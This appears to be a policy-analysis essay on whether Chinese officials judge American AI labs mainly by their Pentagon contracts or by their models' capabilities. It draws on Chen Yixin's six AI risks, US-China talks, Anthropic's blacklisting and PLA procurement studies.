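In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about PRISM, a program through which the agency collected users' data from companies including Google, Microsoft and Apple. The companies denied giving it direct access to their servers. Snowden also said that the agency had hacked computers in mainland China and Hong Kong. These disclosures gave Chinese security officials reason to suspect that Google worked with American intelligence, even without a public announcement.

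China's own system encourages the same suspicion. Officials who have spent their careers under military-civil fusion may find it hard to believe that an American company could truly refuse its government. The commentators who thought Anthropic was bound to lose reasoned this way.

Beijing was acting on its distrust of American technology before OpenAI's Pentagon contract. In NTD's *China Imposes New Export Curbs on 10 US Rare Earth, Defense Companies*, an analyst named Xu said that Chinese government offices, banks and state-owned companies had spent years replacing American technology because they feared infiltration and data leaks. NTD is hostile to Beijing, but Xu's remark made the American losses from the June sanctions look smaller, so it is not obvious propaganda.

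Mao's March 2 statement is also consistent with the reply. She said that American attacks on Chinese infrastructure predated AI and described the companies' service to the state as an established practice.

Even a Chinese official who assumed that American labs would help the Pentagon in some way might not have known that the help would include mapping power grids, or that Washington would blacklist one of its best AI companies rather than accept two restrictions. Such details also have practical uses, since engineers who learn that their power grids are the target know where to look for intruders.

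The threat model shows how much the details could matter. In the earlier example where Beijing already assumes that the military can use 90 percent of American AI, the probability of hostile use starts at 0.8 and the threat at 72. Suppose a new contract changes neither number because Beijing expected it, and then the report about power grids appears. If a hostile United States would be three times as likely as a benign one to make such a plan, the probability rises to about 0.92 and the threat to 83, up 15 percent. These numbers are invented, and three may be too high, because armed forces plan for wars that their governments hope to avoid and the American source described this plan as an answer to Chinese behavior. If a benign United States would be just as likely to make the plan, Beijing learns where it might be hit but not whether Washington intends to attack.

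If Chinese officials had assumed that American companies always obey their government, Anthropic's refusal in the fight over limits should have surprised them, and perhaps reassured them a little. The punishment that followed would then have removed that reassurance. They could have ended the month with roughly the same belief they started with, and a recent example to cite for it.

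## Which AI dangers does Beijing itself put first?

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks from AI in an article published on September 13, 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. His account is fuller than the ministries' replies to reporters, which deal with one event at a time and so don't show which danger worries Beijing most. His ministry runs an intelligence service and the secret police, so he should know a good deal about what American agencies do with AI.

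### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen discusses AI's importance before its dangers. In the opening, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition". He then relays eight points of guidance from Xi Jinping, the first of which is to treat AI as a strategic industry. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), from the financial news service Gelonghui, lists the risks that follow.

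Political security comes first. Chen writes that by June 2026 more than 500 million people in China were using AI products, which were handling over 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) a day. He says "hostile forces" use deepfakes, machine-written posts and automated accounts to produce political rumors cheaply and in bulk. He considers this a form of cognitive warfare and a direct threat to China's political system and ideology. He doesn't blame an American model, and a Chinese one could write the same rumors.

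The second risk is cyberattack, and here Chen does name American products: Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He writes that they mark a new stage in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and fights other AI. He says "some countries and organizations" can now find flaws in bulk, link them into a route through a network and carry out complex break-ins, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He attributes the two models to "American technology companies" but doesn't say which countries he has in mind. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, points out that Chen gives no example of an attack.

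Chen also doesn't discuss China's own hacking. Martin notes that Anthropic had reported days earlier that a Chinese-speaking group was using Claude to look for software flaws. The group, which included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

The third danger is espionage. Chen says foreign spy agencies use AI to gather state data, trade secrets and personal information, but he also blames Chinese users who feed sensitive material into foreign AI products. He warns that outsiders could take control of people's devices through open-source agents such as "Lobster", which became a craze in China in the first half of 2026.

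The fourth risk is technology monopoly. Chen writes that "relevant countries" have an advantage in theory, model design and computing power, and that they protect it in the name of national security through entity lists, technology controls, industry standards and closed-source products. Chen thus treats a company's decision to keep its model closed and a government's export rules as parts of one effort to hold other countries back.

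The fifth risk, to social governance, has little to do with the United States. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can worsen existing prejudices, and when an automated system makes a bad decision, it is hard to tell who is responsible. Chen complains that the law often lags behind.

Chen puts war last. He writes that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. His example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which AI helped combine intelligence, advise commanders and recognize targets. He concludes that AI is moving from a supporting role in war to a key one. He doesn't mention the Maven system or any of the companies that supplied the software.

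In his account of the risks, Chen names models from two American labs but doesn't mention the labs' defense contracts or AGI.

### How much the order matters

Chen would have put political security first whatever he feared most, because official doctrine does. Xi's "holistic approach to national security", which Chen invokes in his opening, treats political security as the foundation of all other kinds. Some Western writers nevertheless see the order as a ranking, or something close to one. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) cites Chen's first risk as evidence that the regime worries most about AI turning against it. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) similarly describes China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. These writers may still be right about the regime.

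The first three risks are also his ministry's daily work, since it exists to stop subversion, hacking and spying. War belongs to the PLA.

Chen had used a similar order five months earlier, in an article on threats in general for the Party journal *Qiushi*. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) gives the list as foreign-backed subversion, hegemonic coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and, last, the technology contest between great powers. Chen probably wasn't ranking the threats by danger. His government had just made AI central to its five-year plan, so he is unlikely to have considered the technology contest less dangerous than terrorism. In the same article he described military AI as a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

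The strength of his wording in September doesn't follow the order of the six headings either. Each heading has its own adverb, and the last is at least as strong as the first. The first says AI affects political security "systemically", and the last says it changes the character of war "fundamentally".

A day after Chen's article appeared, the internet regulator released a new version of its nonbinding AI governance framework. Martin reports that it focuses on autonomous agents and on AI in robots and other machines, and that it identifies loss of control as a core risk. None of Chen's six headings is about loss of control. Two official bodies therefore described the main dangers differently, each in keeping with its own job. The framework also makes it hard to accept VandeHei's claim that China doesn't get worked up about rogue AI.

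Chen's audience was mostly Chinese. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), an English summary for foreign readers, leaves out the entity lists, the Iran conflict and the names of the two models. Xi was due at the White House 11 days after the article appeared, and if Beijing had wanted it to put pressure on Washington, its English-language newspaper would probably have kept the most pointed details. The Chinese text was public, though, and foreign reporters found the names within a day.

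Chen's remedies, as China Daily summarizes them, are also mostly domestic. He wants better coordination between government departments, stricter security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks, new laws, and more research on chips and software. The chip research would help with the fourth risk. He says China opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers", but the summary contains no specific demand of Washington.

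### Why Chen left out the contracts

Chen said nothing about the labs' defense contracts. Politeness before a summit can't explain this, because he was willing to name two American products as signs of a serious threat and to cite an American war. He named one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic and treated them alike, even though OpenAI was supplying the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out with it. If he thought military ties made a lab threatening, he had a good reason to single out OpenAI.

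The article's purpose better explains why it leaves out defense contracts. A Chinese power company can respond to a warning about Mythos by repairing its systems, but it can do nothing about a contract in Washington. Chen might therefore have left the contracts out even if they worried him.

Chen's silence about the contracts is weak evidence for the capability view, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is an even chance that the contracts worry him a good deal. If they do, he would leave them out of an article like this half the time, and if they don't, he would leave them out 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, his silence lowers the chance that they worry him from 50 percent to about 38 percent.

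Researchers close to his ministry had noticed the contracts. Liu Chong heads the technology and strategy center at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. His essay *铁肩担道义，解决真问题* (2026), which Xinhua's website published on June 18, begins with the Pentagon's agreements with several leading technology companies. Liu says they have greatly accelerated the deployment of AI for combat and attracted disapproving attention abroad. He then turns to Mythos and the risk to critical infrastructure. Liu probably began with the agreements because the Pentagon had announced most of them seven weeks earlier and they were still news. But if Chen's order is read as a ranking, Liu's must be too, and Liu's favors the integration view.

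*“中国AI威胁论”* (2026), a September 30 commentary for a state-run website, also brings up Anthropic's extensive cooperation with American national security agencies and a plan for an "AI force" that Donald Trump had announced 11 days before. Its author, Xie Hui, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, complains of a double standard. Reuters had portrayed Chinese work on humanoid robots as preparation for war, although it found no evidence that China had given armed ones to its troops and reported that the US Army was exploring military humanoids as well.

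Xie argues that the risk of a technology should depend on how a country uses it, not on which country has it, so if military AI research is normal for Americans, it is also normal for Chinese researchers. Xie doesn't treat a Pentagon contract as a provocation in itself, which would be hard to reconcile with this position.

### Other official texts

Xi's statements are more general than Chen's. In an April 2025 speech to the Politburo about AI, he called for self-reliance, practical applications and a nationwide mobilization of resources, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Chip controls are an obvious reason to want self-reliance in AI, but Xi wants it in many other technologies too.

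VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI in the five-year plan of March 2026, five times as many as in the previous plan. A five-year plan guides what officials spend and build, so it is probably better evidence of priorities than a speech. The new plan devotes a chapter to computing power, which the chip controls restrict. But a country that wants AI throughout its economy would need more computing power even if it could buy any chip.

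Opening the World AI Conference on July 17, 2026, Xi compared AI to a fast horse that should also run steadily, and said it must always remain under human control. He also urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Xinhua's commentary *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) explains this passage by referring to technology barriers and to developing countries' shortages of computing power. It does not mention the Pentagon or American weapons, although the phrase about placing one country's security above others' could, on its own, refer to American military AI. The Chinese military's news website republished the commentary.

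China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke more directly about military AI on September 23, at a Security Council meeting that OpenAI and Anthropic executives also attended. According to *高度警惕AI武器化风险* (2026), a commentary by a professor in Hangzhou, Fu asked countries to be careful with military AI, avoid misjudgments and arms races, and make sure that people always have the final decision. He also criticized exclusive "small circles" and technology barriers.

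The professor reports no criticism of the companies' work for the Pentagon, although executives from those companies were present. The main danger the commentary describes is that AI will help small armed groups build advanced weapons. Its example is a team of a few people in the Middle East that, according to Anthropic, was using Claude to develop guided rockets and ballistic missiles.

The table compares these texts, going by published accounts of them:

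| Text | Powerful American models | Chip controls | A race to AGI | Labs' defense contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | No | Indirectly, in the call for self-reliance | No | No |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | No | Indirectly, in the plans for computing power and key technologies | AGI, but not a race | No |
| Xi's speech on AI governance, July 2026 | No | Indirectly, in the complaint about national security | No | No |
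| Chen's six risks, September 2026 | Yes, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber | Yes, entity lists and technology controls | No | No, but AI in the Iran conflict |
| Fu at the Security Council, September 2026 | No | Indirectly, in the complaint about technology barriers | No | No, but military AI in general |

Limits on China's access to technology are the only candidate that every text mentions, usually without naming the chip controls. This fits the capability view, but the texts aren't independent. Chen quotes Xi's instructions on AI in his opening paragraph, reproduced in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), and later repeats Xi's phrases about self-reliance and applications almost word for word. Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security* also quotes the Politburo session near the beginning. Once Xi has set a theme, officials repeat it whether or not it worries them most.

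The complaint about technology barriers is also useful to Beijing because many developing countries share it. A complaint about the Pentagon's software suppliers would win less support. And Xi rarely names foreign companies in speeches like these, so he was unlikely to mention the contracts.

The remarks about military AI can't be a reaction to the labs' contracts, because Beijing has used nearly the same words for years. In a position paper submitted to the UN talks on conventional weapons in December 2021, Beijing urged countries, especially major powers, to develop and use military AI carefully and to prevent misjudgment, escalation and arms races, according to Xie. China's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the call for care in October 2023, a year before the frontier labs began signing their main defense deals. Fu's similar remarks at the Security Council mostly restated this position.

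### What Beijing asks for in talks

Officials can fit any number of complaints into an article but have only a few hours with the Americans, so the topics they raise in meetings could be better evidence of their priorities.

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University writes in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that the talks covered technological risks, global governance and "issues of mutual concern". Sun doesn't mention the complaints about chip controls that the Council on Foreign Relations reported, though they would fit in that last category.

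If the Chinese delegation spent its time on chips, the controls probably mattered more to Beijing than AI safety did. But the Geneva talks can't show whether the controls also mattered more than the labs' defense contracts, because Anthropic's partnership with Palantir came six months later.

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that nuclear weapons must always remain under human control. Sun would like Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and would then extend it to other strategic weapons. These measures would limit how armed forces use AI, but they wouldn't stop a lab from working for the Pentagon. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and advises against rushing into detailed military talks, since neither side trusts the other and both would find an agreement hard to verify.

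Unofficial talks have covered similar topics. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks since October 2019. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, writes that such meetings have dealt with loss of control, cyber threats, biological risks and ways to build confidence. Xiao fears that one side could mistake an AI system's malfunction for a deliberate attack, and recommends better communication about major incidents. The deputy director also criticizes export controls and Washington's talk of winning the AI race, but not the labs' defense contracts.

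In May 2026, the same month the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, Xi and Trump agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI. If Beijing had considered the Pentagon agreements a grave provocation, it could have postponed the dialogue. But it also wanted to preserve the trade truce, so it may have gone ahead even if it did see them that way.

The two leaders met again at the White House on September 24, for about 90 minutes. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, quoted in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, Xi said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He proposed that they continue their dialogue, work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and keep it under human control. None of the passages on AI that Stan quotes mentions chip controls or defense contracts. "Guard against each other" may be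 a polite reference to the chip controls, but it could also refer to military AI.

The ministry chose what to publish, so its account may omit disagreements between the two sides. According to that account, Trump called for more cooperation on AI. Hours before the meeting, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The White House had not released its own account by the next morning.

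Chinese officials may have pressed harder on chips in private. The commerce ministry brought up the AI dialogue in its October protest against sanctions on Chinese AI companies, so Beijing apparently sees the talks as a place to object to American restrictions.

No published account of these meetings describes a Chinese request that American labs stop working for the Pentagon. Beijing would find such a promise hard to verify, and Washington could ask for the same limit on the Chinese companies that supply the PLA. So Beijing could have good reason not to raise the labs' contracts even if it strongly dislikes them.

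## Would Beijing feel less threatened if a lab refused defense work?

Beijing has apparently never asked an American lab to give up its Pentagon work, but a lab could still refuse it in the hope of calming China. Anthropic's case is the closest we have to a test of whether that would work. The Pentagon cut the company off in February 2026 after Anthropic insisted on two limits, yet by August Chinese officials reportedly feared its Mythos model more than any other.

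### What Anthropic's exclusion can show

Anthropic worried Beijing more than OpenAI did, even though OpenAI announced a deal for classified work soon after Anthropic lost its own. If Beijing judged American labs mainly by their military ties, OpenAI should have worried it more. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view that Beijing responds mainly to capability, and it shows that a lab cannot make itself look harmless just by being on bad terms with the Pentagon.

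Bloomberg's sources described how worried officials were in August, but not how worried they would have been if Anthropic had kept its defense work, so their accounts are weak evidence of a contract's marginal effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exclusion lowered Beijing's alarm about Anthropic from 80 to 70, and that Mythos then raised it to 110. An observer in August would see only the 110 and might conclude that the exclusion had done nothing. Anthropic announced Mythos less than six weeks after the break, so nobody could have measured Beijing's opinion of the model beforehand.

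There is no good comparison case either. A fair test would need a second lab with an equally capable model, the same attitude to China and a full set of Pentagon contracts. OpenAI comes closest, and China's minister of state security named one model from each company as a cyber threat, but the two labs differ in too many other ways. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is the main earlier case of a lab leaving military work, and no official Chinese comment on it turned up in searches.

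Anthropic's politics make the case harder to interpret. The Next Web calls Anthropic the most hawkish American lab on China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that Alibaba's Qwen developers used Claude's answers to train their own models, and describes the Chinese Communist Party as a more capable threat than any other authoritarian government. Chinese officials could resent Anthropic for these statements regardless of what its model could do or who bought it. A lab with milder views might have earned more goodwill by leaving defense work.

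Anthropic also never refused defense work. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy quotes Amodei's February 26 statement that the company had a "strong preference" for continuing to serve the military. Amodei promised to help the Pentagon switch providers without disrupting operations if it dropped Anthropic. Anthropic's two limits still allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to spy on China or to choose targets that a person then approved.

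### The National Security Agency kept using Mythos

The Pentagon did not fully carry out the exclusion. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview despite the blacklist. Two sources confirmed this, and one said use was spreading in the department. Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model, but most other organizations with access were using it to scan their own systems for flaws.

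By August, current and former officials had told the New York Times that the government was running critical tests of whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks (*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*, 2026). One senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting the model off would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The officials did not name the networks, but China's would be an obvious choice, and according to earlier reports the agency was looking for weaknesses in them.

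Senior agency officials also argued that repairing the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. Even such defensive work weakens Beijing's position, in a typical security dilemma, because each hole the Americans close is one that Chinese hackers can no longer use in a war. Chinese hackers broke into American power grids, water systems and communications networks during the Biden administration, in the campaigns that American officials call Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon.

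The rest of the removal was uneven. In mid-July the Air Force ordered contractors to take Anthropic's products out of the software in weapons and control systems by September 1. Within a month it told them to disregard the order for the time being. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Korean news site iNews24, which relayed the BBC's story, says that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but found Claude in too many systems.

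So in August a Chinese official had no reason to think of Anthropic as outside the American military, because the agency most likely to hack China was testing the model best suited to the job. The episode shows what happens when a lab loses its contract but at least one American agency still has its model. It suggests that Beijing cares more about what American agencies can use than about which labs have signed contracts. It doesn't show whether Beijing would feel less threatened if a lab kept a model like Mythos away from the government entirely.

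A lab that tried to refuse defense work might not succeed. One of Axios' sources said the National Security Agency was among the roughly 40 organizations Anthropic had given access, so the company seems to have agreed to the agency's use. If it had refused, Washington could have invoked the Defense Production Act, as officials had threatened to do in February.

### When one lab leaves, another signs

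Before the break, Claude was the only model running on the military's classified systems, while OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available only on unclassified ones, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). By May 1 the Pentagon had signed up seven companies for secure networks: OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms*, which takes the list from the Wall Street Journal.

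OpenAI and xAI seem to have taken over most of Claude's military work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said at a September 10 briefing that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, and that everything on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

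Both men had reasons to make the change sound painless, since Michael was defending the Pentagon's side of a lawsuit and Sankar was selling Maven. Scientific American described the process as slow because engineers had to remove Claude from one system at a time and each replacement had to pass strict security reviews. But even on the least flattering account, the military took about eight months to replace a supplier it had relied on heavily, and it fought a war during that time with Claude still running.

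The break may even have left the Pentagon with more AI than before. Michael called relying on one model a mistake and said the main idea now was to have several. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported in April that generals and combatant commanders had also begun calling small defense startups. Some of this would have happened anyway. Google, OpenAI and xAI had held Pentagon awards since the summer of 2025, and the Pentagon cleared Grok for classified work in the same month as the break. Still, a Chinese planner hoping the quarrel would slow the American military would have seen the number of frontier suppliers on classified networks rise from one in January to several by May.

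The replacements also did not come with stricter rules. OpenAI said that its agreement excluded mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Duffy points out that OpenAI can enforce these limits only by ending the contract. Anthropic had assumed it was free to do that too, but the government blacklisted it when it tried to hold its position.

The threat model shows when a refusal could matter. Suppose Beijing rates the best American model at 100, thinks the military can use 90 percent of what the labs offer, and puts the probability of hostile use at 0.8. The threat is then 100 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 72. If the lab with the best model refuses defense work and the military turns to a model rated 95, the threat falls by 5 percent, to 68.4. If Washington then punishes the lab and Beijing responds by raising its estimate of the probability of hostile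 use to 0.84, the threat returns to 71.8.

If the next-best model rates only 60, the same refusal cuts the threat by 40 percent, to 43.2. So a refusal matters most when a lab is far ahead of the others, which is also when Washington has the strongest reason not to accept it. The military replaced Claude for reading reports but kept Mythos for hacking, because officials thought they could not yet replace it.

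A refusal by every lab would be different, but it is unlikely. If eight companies each had an even chance of refusing and decided independently, the chance that at least one would sign would be 99.6 percent. With only the three closest substitutes for Claude, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, it would still be 87.5 percent. But the companies do not decide independently. One lab's stand might embarrass others into following it, as the Google employees who protested against Maven hoped. In 2026 OpenAI did the opposite and announced its deal within a day.

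This is also a problem for some of the labs' defenders. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argued for closer ties with the labs in their *Foreign Affairs* article *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), which called for partnerships "rather than dramatic public spats", according to Hvylya. If suppliers are as easy to swap as Michael says, Anthropic's exclusion hardly weakened the Pentagon. If they aren't, it did, and Beijing had some reason to feel safer. It is hard to argue both that one lab's refusal would badly hurt American defense and that it would make no difference to China.

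### Which work could matter most

A contract can cover anything from drafting memos to breaking into a power grid, and Beijing has no reason to fear these equally.

| Work | What the American military has used frontier models for | How it could harm China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office tasks | Drafting and research on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work | Indirectly, by making a large bureaucracy more efficient |
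| Intelligence analysis | Turning masses of raw information into readable summaries | By showing American commanders more of what Chinese forces are doing |
| Targeting | Reportedly finding targets, giving coordinates and assessing strikes in Iran | By letting American forces hit more targets faster in a war |
| Cyber operations | Testing whether Mythos can enter protected foreign networks | By exposing Chinese infrastructure and secrets in peacetime as well as in war |

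Office software probably matters least. One official told Vincent that staff must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in, so habits are changing. But another complained that GenAI.mil could not run agents or connect to email, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. A Chinese analyst who read that complaint would not worry much about the contract behind the software.

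Intelligence analysis is harder to classify because it can overlap with targeting. Scientific American describes Claude as a tool that summarizes information and "can't pull a trigger". *The Silent Front* cites people familiar with Maven who say that Claude was instrumental in identifying targets and supplying precise coordinates. Both accounts can be true, since a summary of satellite images of a site gives a planner most of what they need to put it on a target list.

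There are good reasons to put cyber operations first. They go on in peacetime, so Beijing can fear them without expecting a war. China is one of the main targets, whereas the published cases of AI-assisted targeting come from Iran and Venezuela. Model quality also matters more in cyber operations. A second-rate model can summarize a report nearly as well as the best one, but a software flaw is valuable only while the other side doesn't know about it, and China's own models will find the easier flaws. Beijing's most specific protest about American labs, in March 2026, was about a plan to scan Chinese power grids.

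If Chinese leaders think a war over Taiwan is likely, the Maven targeting system that American forces used in Iran should frighten them more than any amount of hacking. But Maven kept working after ChatGPT and Grok replaced Claude, so no single lab could have removed that threat by refusing defense work.

A lab could in principle keep selling office software and refuse cyber work against China, but Beijing would struggle to see the difference. The Pentagon insists on being able to use models for "all lawful purposes", which covers everything in the table, and no outsider can check what a model does on a classified network. Published accounts mention no Chinese official giving OpenAI credit for excluding the National Security Agency from its agreement.

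Chinese officials also know from their own military's use of AI that a company's refusal can mean little. In 2025 BusinessWorld carried a Reuters report on a dozen PLA tenders that called for DeepSeek's models. Anyone can download those models, so the PLA and its contractors can use them whether or not DeepSeek wants a military customer. An American lab's refusal could matter more, because the best American models are closed and the Pentagon generally needs a lab's help to run them on its own networks.

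### Would China's military build AI regardless?

A lab might refuse defense work to slow an arms race rather than to reassure Beijing. That would make sense only if the PLA's plans depended partly on what American labs did.

Probasco and colleagues provide the most detailed public evidence about those plans. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to select these from a larger set of procurement documents, and a language model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and mostly left robots, vehicles and chips for later work.

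The PLA requested AI for many purposes, including software to recognize submarines from sonar data, calculate satellite orbits and control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Other units asked for a library of deepfakes in at least ten languages and tools to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests experiments rather than finished weapons.

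Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA emphasizes countering American strengths, above all submarines and satellites, which worried it long before any frontier lab worked for the Pentagon. The PLA would still have wanted to find American submarines if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all turned the Pentagon down. It also has reasons for pursuing AI that have little to do with American AI. It hopes that decision-support software will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, and its doctrine treats AI as the next stage of modernization after networks and data.

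The study's authors acknowledge that it covers only public documents and that they did not count requests by type, because many were vague or mixed several tasks. The emphasis on submarines is therefore their impression after reading the requests, not a measured share. The requests also don't show whether anyone delivered a working product. CSET's companion study of 2,857 contract awards from the same two years found that 1,560 different organizations won work, and having so many suppliers would make the effort hard to stop from outside.

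American contracts may still influence the PLA, because an army that would buy AI anyway may buy more of it, or buy it sooner, when its rival does. The requests show that the PLA had enough motives of its own to start buying AI, but not how fast it would have moved if American labs had stayed out.

### Chinese military researchers and American models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used American models to train their own (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). The report draws on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analyzed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters verified them and found about two dozen more cases. The papers have distillation in common, although some simply shrink an existing image-recognition program to fit on a drone.

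Researchers from PLA Unit 96941 wanted help with sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsafe for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. Reuters describes the unit as a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) suggests it may belong to the Rocket Force. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a system that monitors social media.

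This research evidently used Claude's outputs even though Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China. The researchers treated American civilian models as something to learn from, and would have found a lab's models just as useful if the lab had refused to work for the Pentagon. That fits the capability view, although it is evidence of interest more than of fear.

Chip controls seem to have encouraged the practice. In November, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported on a second Reuters review, which covered more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found Chinese organizations using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways and linked this to China's effort to offset the tightening controls.

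### Do PLA programs follow contracts or models?

If American defense contracts drove the PLA's AI programs, new programs should appear soon after the contracts. The dated examples don't show that pattern.

| PLA or defense-industry activity | Date | What it followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 9,000 AI requests | January 2023 to December 2024 | Neither a contract nor any one model; nearly all came before the labs' main defense deals |
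| GPT-3.5 used to summarize code | Published in 2025, from earlier experiments | The release of an American civilian model |
| Patent application for a military intelligence model | December 2024 | Unclear; Anthropic and Palantir had announced their partnership a month before |
| Request for a cyber training range that works with DeepSeek | March 2025 | Probably DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025 |
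| Growing number of requests for DeepSeek's models | Through 2025 | A Chinese model release, though the Pentagon's awards to four labs fell in the middle |

Cheung estimates that Chinese military papers appear one to two years after the work they describe, so the experiments in the Reuters report mostly date from 2023 and 2024. Recorded Future (2025) reported the patent application. A state-owned defense institute would have needed to move very fast to design an intelligence model in response to a partnership announced the month before, so the timing is probably a coincidence.

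The clearest link is with DeepSeek, whose models the PLA very likely adopted rapidly in early 2025, according to Recorded Future. That March, a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a training range that had to include "intelligent attack" features, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In October, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools from the previous six months.

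A procurement request that names DeepSeek was almost certainly prompted in part by DeepSeek's release. It need not reflect alarm, because armies buy good, cheap tools when they become available. The Pentagon's awards of June and July 2025 could also have added to the demand without being mentioned in the requests, since a procurement officer has no reason to mention OpenAI when requesting translation software.

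The awards may also be too recent to have had much effect, and the systematic sample ends in December 2024, six months before OpenAI won its contract. McFaul and Bresnick are already reviewing PLA documents from 2025 and 2026. A count by month and type of work could show whether requests for command or cyber software jumped after the Pentagon announced its largest groups of deals in July 2025 and May 2026, or after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.
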